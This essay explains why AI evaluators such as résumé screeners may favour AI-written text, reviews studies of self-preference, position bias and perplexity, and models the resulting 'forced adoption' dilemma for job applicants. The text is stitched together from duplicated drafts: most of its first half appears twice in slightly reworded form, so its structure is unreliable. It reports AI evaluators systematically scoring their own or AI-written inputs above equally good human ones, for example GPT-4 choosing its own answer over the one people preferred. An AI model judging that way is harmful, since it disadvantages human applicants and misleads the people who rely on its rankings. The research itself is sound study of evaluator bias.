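# Forced adoption when AI evaluators reward AI-written inputs

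## Who uses AI to select, and why it may favour AI writing

When a person applies for an accounting job, a large language model may now screen their résumé before a recruiter sees it. A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, which allows it to write, answer questions and grade. The employer's model scores each résumé against the job description, and a recruiter opens only those near the top. Applicants can also use language models to draft or polish their résumés. If the employer's model gives higher scores to text written by a language model, applicants have a reason to use one even if the rewriting adds no information for the recruiter. This pressure is called forced adoption because people take up AI to avoid losing out, and not necessarily because it improves their work.

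The arrangement also exists outside hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point to social media, where users polish posts with language models and platforms moderate the posts with similar ones. They also point to academic publishing, where researchers use language models on their manuscripts and some journals and conferences have begun testing the models as reviewers. Shopping assistants and AI search engines choose among products and web pages similarly.

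An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people who offer something and people who choose, such as an employer's résumé-screening software. Its AI evaluator is the model that scores, ranks or picks among the inputs. The writer model is the one the applicant used to write or rewrite the résumé. The evaluator and writer can be the same model without the applicant or the employer knowing it. Xu and colleagues note that mistakes at this early stage are hard to correct, because a qualified applicant whom the software rejects never reaches the interview, where someone might have noticed the mistake.

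### How a language model evaluates text

Every evaluation starts with a prompt containing instructions, the text or texts to assess and sometimes a list of criteria. The evaluator then scores one text or picks between two. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used both formats on summaries of news articles. For single texts, they asked for a rating from one to five. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could average the ratings, weighted by probability. If a model puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "5", the score is 4.4. For pairs, they asked which summary was better and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

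When a model chooses between two texts, their order can affect its choice. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2, a small open model, 89%. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found the same effect in a mixture of older and newer models that chose between descriptions of products, papers and films. Across 27 runs, position decided a median of 40% of the items. The models favoured different positions, with one choosing the first text nine times in ten and another choosing the second about as often.

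Because an evaluator may favour a text for its position, experimenters ask twice, once in each order. Some average the two answers, while *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts contradictory answers as a tie. Averaging cancels the advantage of position but pulls every result towards 50%, as *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) shows with a calculation. Suppose an evaluator picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, the AI text wins only 58% of the time (half of 80, plus nine tenths of 20), even though the evaluator strongly prefers it when position doesn't decide the choice.

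Scoring each text in a separate prompt, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) does, avoids the problem but introduces others. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which compared ratings of health answers, GPT-5 was much harsher than the human evaluators and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more lenient. Such differences matter a good deal if the employer sets a pass mark, but little if one model ranks all the applicants. Scores can also bunch together. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found two that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring points of a seven-point scale.

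Length is a separate distortion, since evaluators tend to choose the longer of two answers. Their scores can closely follow a countable feature. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, against 0.44 for human raters, though these ratings measured wordiness, not merit. Laurito and colleagues told their writer models to match the word count of the human abstracts, because otherwise the AI abstracts came out two to three times as long. Such controls deal with known distortions one at a time. Neither they nor averaging over several evaluators removes a bias that all the evaluators share.

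### Self-recognition

Researchers have offered four explanations for why an evaluator might score AI text higher. The evaluator may recognise its own output, or it may give higher scores to any text it can easily predict. The companies behind the writer model and the evaluator may have trained both towards the same preferences. Or the AI text may be better. If recognition drives the scores, only the employer's own model will help the accounting applicant. If shared training does, almost any recent model will help. If the text really is better, the employer benefits too.

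Much of the evidence concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by humans or other models. AI–AI bias is the broader preference of an AI evaluator for AI-written presentations in general, beyond any preference shown by human judges of the same texts. The two are easy to confuse, and a finding about one often doesn't settle whether the other exists.

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. By recognition they meant only that a model can identify which of two texts it wrote more often than chance. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time. All three models they tested also tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over summaries written by humans. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, and the preference increased roughly linearly with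 recognition accuracy.

Later work mostly counts against recognition as a general explanation. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, texts by all ten and asked which model had written each. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the 10% expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked these families with high quality. In an earlier test by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models similarly picked the answer they rated best, whoever had written it.

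Other evidence does link self-preference to self-recognition. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, that reached 1.88 on programming tasks for outputs a model correctly identified as its own. But if a model tends to claim whatever text it would rate highly, as Davidson's result suggests, the high rating could be causing the "recognition". *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a cleaner test, in which replacing words with synonyms lowered both self-recognition and self-preference, so word choice explains some of the effect. However, self-preference rose when the evaluator paraphrased the rival answer in full, which should have removed every difference of style. The paper's explanation is that once the style is the same, the evaluator favours the answer whose content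 it agrees with.

Explicit labels can also change scores. Chae and colleagues labelled items of matched quality "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had produced the item. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in a test on medical answers, revealing the real identities weakened self-preference slightly, by about 8%. Résumés don't normally carry such labels, so the unlabelled case is the relevant one for the accounting applicant.

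### Predictable text and shared training

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that recognition is beside the point and that evaluators overrate text they find familiar. Their measure of familiarity is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a particular model. As the model goes through the text, it assigns a probability to each word before reaching it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

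perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives each of three words in a cover letter a probability of 0.5, their perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely words at each step. If the words in another applicant's less common phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity, which is the inverse of that mean, is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model because it generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

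Wataoka and colleagues used a collection of 33,000 conversations, in which people had voted between answers from two models, to measure GPT-4's bias toward its own answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as evaluator agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. They defined bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.52. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user and then listed some. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

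For six open models, the experimenters also computed perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the six favoured the more predictable answer, four of them more strongly than the human voters did. For most, it made little difference whether the evaluator had written that answer. Evaluators may therefore prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. The experimenters could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

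Later measurements support part of this. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), text from the evaluator's own model family had an average perplexity of about 2 for that evaluator, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated preference for the evaluator's own family by 61%, so the rest must have another cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares outputs that were all highly predictable to the evaluator. The self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity seems to explain a large part of the preference in some tasks and a smaller part in others.

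In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had a model rate short stories on eleven scales. Stories that were more predictable to the model tended to score higher on every scale, even originality and surprise.

Shared training is hard to separate from familiarity. Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of web text and then adjust them towards answers that raters approve of, so a sentence that is likely under one model is often likely under another. The shared-training explanation adds the prediction that evaluators should favour AI text in general, with little extra preference for their own. Żatuchin tested this on data from Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each wrote descriptions and each chose between the AI and human versions. Żatuchin subtracted how attractive each writer's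 text was to all the evaluators and how much each evaluator favoured AI text overall. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test would very probably have detected an effect of five points. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so the result is relevant to that business.

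Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without using any prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's selections without knowing who had made them. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. Yet self-preference fell to 0.003 points on the seven-point scale once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the raters, and excluded two models whose ratings barely varied. If evaluators favoured their own choices of content, the effect should have appeared here, so its absence also suggests that they favour the wording.

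Żatuchin cites several studies in which evaluators favoured models from the same family as their own by 3 to 12 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that evaluators favoured answers from the same family about as much as answers from their own model. An applicant might therefore do well with any model, and slightly better with one from the same family as the employer's.

### Better writing

The remaining explanation is that AI evaluators score AI text higher because it is better. Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where an answer key exists. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong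 and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Even that figure may reflect confusion more than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reasoned that a model that cannot solve a problem is also a poor judge of solutions to it. So they replaced the evaluator's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and found that the evaluator usually voted for it just as readily. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In their rerun of the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed none. However, the quality labels in that rerun came from GPT-5, and Roytburg and colleagues warn against treating AI-made labels as a gold standard.

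The effect still appears in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every evaluator ranked its own medical answers higher than outside models ranked them, and the gap remained after controlling for order and generosity.

The control can't show whether evaluators favour AI text in general, which matters for forced adoption. Its substitute answers also came from language models, so a general preference for AI text would have raised the votes for both sets of answers and cancelled out. Other attempts to isolate self-preference have the same limitation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that came from other language models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no preference for the evaluator's own family after subtracting, among other things, whatever the evaluators from other families had in common. These are sensible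 ways to measure self-preference, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a human-written résumé starts at a disadvantage.

People sometimes prefer AI text too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had improved, especially for clarity, but they preferred the original for a substantial share of passages. An evaluator that chose the clearer version would be working as intended.

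### The human baseline

To separate bias from better writing, an experimenter can keep the candidate or product the same and change only the text. The evaluator sees one version by a human and one by a writer model, in both orders. People who don't know which is which then choose between the same two versions, and their choices form the human baseline:

AI–AI bias = share of AI versions the evaluator picks − share that blind human judges pick

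If the evaluator picks the AI version 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, the bias is 20 percentage points. The 10 points by which the human rate exceeds 50% count as better writing. Laurito and colleagues adapted the design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive the same application under names that suggest different ethnic groups. They reason that people should also notice any real merit in the AI prose, so they treat the human choices as a "plausible upper limit" on genuine signs of quality.

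Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that human text may be less polished even when its substance is the same, and that an evaluator trained on effective communication may be rewarding effectiveness. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that the human judges are there to check this. If people do not find the AI version more effective, it is effective only at persuading other models. I think this reply succeeds against the objection as stated, but it relies on human judgment as the standard, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

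## Who uses AI to select, and why it may favour AI writing

An employer hiring an accountant may now use a large language model to screen résumés before a recruiter reads them. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and it can use this ability to write, answer questions and grade. The employer's model scores each résumé against the job description, and the recruiter opens only those with the highest scores. Applicants can also use language models to draft or polish their résumés. If the employer's model gives higher scores to text written by a language model, applicants have a reason to use one even if the rewriting tells the recruiter nothing new. This pressure is called forced adoption. People take up AI because they lose out without it, not necessarily because it improves their work.

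The same arrangement exists outside hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, give two examples. On social media, users polish posts with language models, and platforms may moderate those posts with similar models. In academic publishing, authors use language models on their manuscripts, and some journals and conferences have begun to try them in peer review. Shopping assistants similarly choose among products, and AI search engines among web pages.

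An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people who offer something and people who choose, such as an employer's screening software. Its AI evaluator is the model that scores, ranks or picks among the inputs. The writer model is the one an applicant uses to write or rewrite a résumé. The evaluator and writer can be the same model without the applicant or the employer knowing. Xu and colleagues note that mistakes in early screening are hard to correct, because a qualified applicant the software rejects never reaches the interview, where someone might have noticed the mistake.

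### How a language model evaluates text

Every evaluation starts with a prompt containing the instructions, the text to assess and sometimes a list of criteria. The evaluator then either scores one text or picks between two. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used both formats on summaries of news articles. For single summaries, they asked for a rating from one to five. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could average the ratings, weighting each by its probability. For example, a model that puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" gives a score of 4.4. For pairs, they asked which summary was better and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

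When a model compares two texts, their order can affect which one it chooses. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2, a small open model, 89%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found the same effect in models that chose between descriptions of products, papers and films. Across 27 runs, position decided a median of 40% of the items. One model chose the first text nine times in ten, and another chose the second about as often.

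Experimenters therefore ask twice, once in each order. Some average the two answers, while Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, count two contradictory verdicts as a tie. Averaging cancels the advantage of position, but it also pulls results towards 50%, which can hide a strong preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) show this with a calculation in *AI–AI bias*. If an evaluator picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, the AI text wins only 58% of the time over both orders (half of 80, plus nine tenths of 20).

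*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each text in a separate prompt. But models can differ widely in how harshly they score. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison of ratings in global health, GPT-5 was much harsher than the human evaluators and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more lenient. This matters a good deal if the employer sets a pass mark, but little if one model ranks all the applicants. Some models also bunch their scores together. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found two that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring points of a seven-point scale.

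Length is a separate distortion, since evaluators tend to choose the longer of two answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its raw length, against 0.44 for human raters. These were ratings of wordiness, not merit, but they indicate how closely models' scores can follow a countable feature. Laurito and colleagues told their writer models to match the word count of human abstracts, because otherwise the AI abstracts came out two to three times as long. Such controls deal with known distortions one at a time. Neither these controls nor averaging over several evaluators removes a bias that all the evaluators share.

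### Self-recognition

Researchers have offered four explanations for why an evaluator might give AI text the better score. The evaluator may recognise its own output, or it may give higher scores to any text it can easily predict. The companies behind the writer model and the evaluator may have trained both towards the same preferences. Or the AI text may be better. If recognition drives the scores, the accounting applicant will benefit only from using the employer's own model, whereas almost any recent model will help if the cause is shared training. If the AI text is better, the employer also benefits.

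AI–AI bias is an evaluator's preference for AI-written presentations in general, beyond any preference human judges show for the same texts. Much of the evidence concerns self-preference, a narrower tendency of a model to favour its own text over text by humans or other models. The two are easy to confuse, but a finding about one often doesn't show whether the other exists.

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. By "recognise" they meant only that a model can tell its own texts from others' more often than chance. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time. The models they tested also tended to prefer their own summaries, especially over those written by humans. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, the preference increased roughly linearly with recognition accuracy.

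Later work mostly counts against recognition as a general explanation. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, texts by all ten and asked which model had written each. The models were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked these families with high quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test by Davidson and colleagues with a similar outcome, in which models picked the answer they rated best, whoever wrote it.

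Other evidence does link self-preference to self-recognition. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. On programming tasks, the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that a model correctly identified as its own. But if a model tends to claim whatever text it would rate highly, as Davidson's result suggests, the high rating could be causing the "recognition". *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) intervened more directly by replacing words with synonyms. This lowered both self-recognition and self-preference, so word choice accounts for some of the effect. But when the evaluator paraphrased the rival answer in full, which should have removed the differences in style, self-preference went up. The paper's explanation is that once the style is the same, the evaluator favours the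 answer whose content it agrees with.

Explicit labels can also move scores. Chae and colleagues labelled items of matched quality "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Average ratings were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under the "own" label, regardless of who had produced the item. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that revealing the real identities in a test on medical answers made self-preference about 8% weaker. Résumés don't normally carry such a label, so the unlabelled case is the relevant one for the accounting applicant.

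### Predictable text and shared training

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that evaluators overrate familiar text, whoever wrote it. Their measure of familiarity is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a particular model. As the model goes through the text, it assigns a probability to each word before reaching it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

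perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives each of three words in a cover letter a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if it had faced two equally likely words at each step. If the words in another applicant's less common phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity, its reciprocal, is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it writes by choosing words it gives a high probability.

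Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. As an evaluator, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. They defined bias as the difference between these two rates, which was 0.52 for GPT-4. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user and then listed some. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

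The experimenters could also compute perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, for six open models. Most of the six favoured the more predictable answer, four of them more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the evaluator had written that answer. Self-preference may therefore be a by-product of familiarity. However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the model with the largest bias.

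Later measurements support part of this explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), an evaluator's typical perplexity was about 2 on text from its own model family and about 4 on text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the estimated preference for the family by 61%, so the rest must have another cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the evaluator and still found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference in some tasks and less in others.

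In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had a model rate short stories on eleven scales. Stories that were more predictable to the model tended to score higher on every scale, even originality and, more weakly, surprise.

Shared training is hard to separate from familiarity. Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of text and then adjust them towards answers that raters approve of, so a sentence that one model is likely to write is often likely from another. The shared-training explanation also predicts that evaluators should favour AI text in general, with little extra preference for their own. Żatuchin tested this on data from Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each wrote descriptions and each chose between the AI and human versions. Żatuchin subtracted how attractive each model's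 text was to all the evaluators and how much each evaluator favoured AI text overall. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test would very probably have detected an effect of five points. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, a business to which the result is relevant.

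The experiment by Chae and colleagues, which involved no prose, is consistent with this. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the selections without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the right model half the time, against 10% by chance. Yet self-preference in the average score was close to zero (0.003 points out of seven) once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each model rated, and excluded two models whose ratings barely varied. This suggests that when evaluators favour their own writing, they are responding to the wording rather than the choice of content.

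Evaluators can also favour writing by other models in their own family. Żatuchin cites several studies in which this advantage was 3 to 12 points, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* it was about as large as the advantage for the evaluator's own answers. An applicant might do well with any model and slightly better with one from the same family as the employer's.

### Better writing

AI text may also score higher because it is better. Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the test, chose its own solution to a mathematics problem and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was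 right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Even that figure may reflect confusion more than favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that cannot solve a problem may also be a poor judge of solutions to it. So they replaced the evaluator's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the evaluator voted for it just as readily. It mostly did, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons exceeded this control. In their rerun of the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no such excess, but GPT-5 supplied the quality labels, and Roytburg and colleagues warn against treating AI-made labels as a gold standard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, however, every evaluator ranked its own medical answers higher than outside models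 ranked them, and the gap remained after controlling for order and generosity.

The studies in this debate use sensible methods to measure self-preference, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a human-written résumé starts at a disadvantage. The substitute answers in the control also came from language models, so a general preference for AI text would have raised the votes for both sets of answers and cancelled out. Other attempts to isolate self-preference have the same limitation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments from other language models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no preference for the evaluator's own family after subtracting, among other things, the average effect among evaluators from other families.

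People sometimes prefer AI text too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. An evaluator that chose the clearer version would be working as intended.

### The human baseline

To separate bias from better writing, an experimenter can keep the candidate or product the same and change only the text. The evaluator sees one version by a human and one by a writer model, in both orders. People who don't know which is which then choose between the same two versions, and their choices form the human baseline:

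AI–AI bias = share of AI versions the evaluator picks − share that blind human judges pick

If the evaluator picks the AI version 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, the bias is 20 percentage points. The 10 points by which people exceed an even split count as better writing. Laurito and colleagues adapted the design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive the same application under names that suggest different ethnic groups. They treat the human choices as a "plausible upper limit" on genuine signs of quality, reasoning that people should also see any real merit in the AI prose.

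Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that human text may seem less polished even when its substance is the same, and that an evaluator trained on effective communication may be rewarding effectiveness. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that they had recruited human judges to check this. If people do not find the AI version more effective, it is effective only at persuading other models. The reply meets the objection but takes human opinion as the ground truth, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

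Comparing an evaluator's ratings with those of human readers can change how we interpret its preference for AI writing. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 stories by people and 100 by language models, and told neither the human readers nor the evaluator which were which. The readers rated the two groups about equally, with the AI stories clearly ahead on only two of the eleven scales. The evaluator rated the AI stories higher on all eleven scales and gave every AI story full marks on six. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the evaluator gave them 310 on a chess-style rating scale on which GPT-5.2 reached 2490. Both studies compare different works, so they are less controlled than a test that compares two versions of the same résumé.

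Human judges can be wrong about quality. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) conceded in *AI-AI Bias*, an earlier draft of the same work, that language models "may be 'superhuman' shoppers", able to pick up signs of quality that people miss. People also disagree with one another. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test on business decisions, a model's ratings correlated more strongly with the human evaluators' ratings than the humans' ratings did with each other, partly because the model exaggerated the gap between the best and worst answers. The thirteen-person panel in Laurito and colleagues therefore provides only a rough baseline.

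Even with more judges, the comparison could not show whether applicants with AI-polished résumés turn out to be better or worse accountants than other applicants, because both versions of the résumé describe the same person. An evaluator that favours polished résumés could be responding to a real difference between applicants that human readers overlook, or to one that does not exist.

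## How an evaluator's preference becomes pressure to use AI

Suppose 100 equally qualified accountants apply for a job and the employer's software shortlists ten of them. If the software favours AI-written résumés, an applicant who uses a language model has a better chance, but this lowers the other applicants' chances because there are still only ten places. The size of the advantage depends on how many of the others also use AI.

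### The adoption game

Let a be the fraction of applicants the software shortlists and x the share of applicants who use AI. Let r be how many times as likely the software is to pick an AI-written application as a human-written one from an equally good applicant. If a non-user's chance is p, a user's chance is rp. The average over all applicants has to equal a, because the number of places is fixed:

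x × rp + (1 − x) × p = a

Solving for p gives the two chances:

non-user's chance = a / (1 + x(r − 1))

user's chance = r × a / (1 + x(r − 1))

Suppose a is 10%, r is 1.4, a place on the shortlist is worth $2,000 to an applicant, and using AI costs $20 in fees and time. These numbers are illustrative, but an r of 1.4 is within the range Xu and colleagues found when they simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the evaluator's own model were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés, which corresponds to an r between 1.23 and 1.60.

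| Share using AI | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Advantage of using AI | Gain after the $20 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (first user) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 points | $60 |
| 25% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 3.6 points | $53 |
| 50% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.3 points | $47 |
| 75% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 3.1 points | $42 |
| 100% (last holdout) | 7.1% | 10.0% | 2.9 points | $37 |

The first applicant to use AI raises their chance from 10% to 14%. As others follow, the chances of users and non-users both fall, and once everyone uses AI, each applicant's chance is 10% again. If only one applicant doesn't use AI, that applicant's chance is 7.1%. The advantage in the fourth column is the adoption pressure, which is what an applicant loses by not using AI, given the evaluator's preference and rivals' choices.

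In every row of the table, applicants do better by using AI than by not using it. But if everyone uses it, nobody's odds improve, and the expected value of applying falls from $200 to $180. Once about 68% of applicants use AI, even those who use it are worse off than they were when nobody did.

Both r and a can change in practice. The advantage probably shrinks when the evaluator has other evidence. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compared cover letters from eleven language models. The largest average advantage of any writer model fell from 0.45 points on a ten-point scale to 0.12 when the evaluators also saw the CV. The study compared AI models with each other rather than with human writers, but a preference for AI text over human text could weaken in the same way.

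The shortlisted fraction, a, can also fall. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, argue that employers become more selective when technology makes it easier to apply. If applications doubled and the number of places stayed the same, a would be 5%. The last applicant not using AI would then gain only about $9 per application by using it, after paying the $20.

### Why adoption is "forced"

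The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma. In the original, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a version in international relations, in which each state has reason to arm whatever the others do, although all would benefit from mutual restraint. The paper also summarises work by Dawes, who concluded from experiments that people cooperate more when they understand the dilemma and have reason to trust the others. Job applicants have little reason to trust each other because they are mostly strangers and cannot see whether the others used AI.

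Whether the dilemma arises depends on what AI costs. If it costs less than about $57, which is what the last holdout loses without it, applicants gain by using it however many others do. Above $80, even the first user would lose money. Between these amounts, some applicants use AI and the rest are better off without it. At $65, for example, adoption stops at about 58%. Cheaper AI therefore makes universal adoption more likely, but it also reduces what each applicant wastes.

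Nobody orders the accountant to use AI, but adoption is "forced" in the sense that refusing leaves the accountant with a lower chance of being chosen than before, because of the evaluator's preference and other people's choices. Paying the $20 protects against falling behind. Laurito and colleagues call such a cost a gate tax, meaning that paying for AI access becomes a condition of competing on equal terms. Similarly, candidates may buy an interview suit mainly because the others will be wearing one.

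The pressure is weaker for applicants who have other good options. It is strongest for people who need the job but can hardly afford AI, since they must either pay for it anyway or accept a worse chance of being hired.

### When some applicants pay more than others

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. An institution first fixes a rule for accepting people, and the people then change what they submit. In the standard model, described in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), they do so whenever they gain more from the change than they lose by making it. The accountants decide the same way, but they also compete for a fixed number of places.

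Suppose using AI would cost half of the accountants $20 and the other half $70, perhaps because they would need to learn how to use it. When half use AI, the advantage is worth about $67, so the accountants with the $20 cost adopt it and the others don't. On average, the users get 5.8 of the ten places, although the two groups are equally qualified.

An employer can make this inequality worse by trying to prevent manipulation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule harder to game widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. A higher standard may stop some people from manipulating their applications, but it also increases the burden on qualified people who must change theirs to pass.

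*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) adapts strategic classification to AI-edited résumés. In its model, editing is free, so applicants submit whichever version scores higher. AI can change style features such as vocabulary and grammar, but not qualifications. Employers choose the lowest pass mark that no unqualified applicant can reach. If AI raises the scores of unqualified applicants, employers have to raise the pass mark, and some qualified applicants without good AI tools fall below it.

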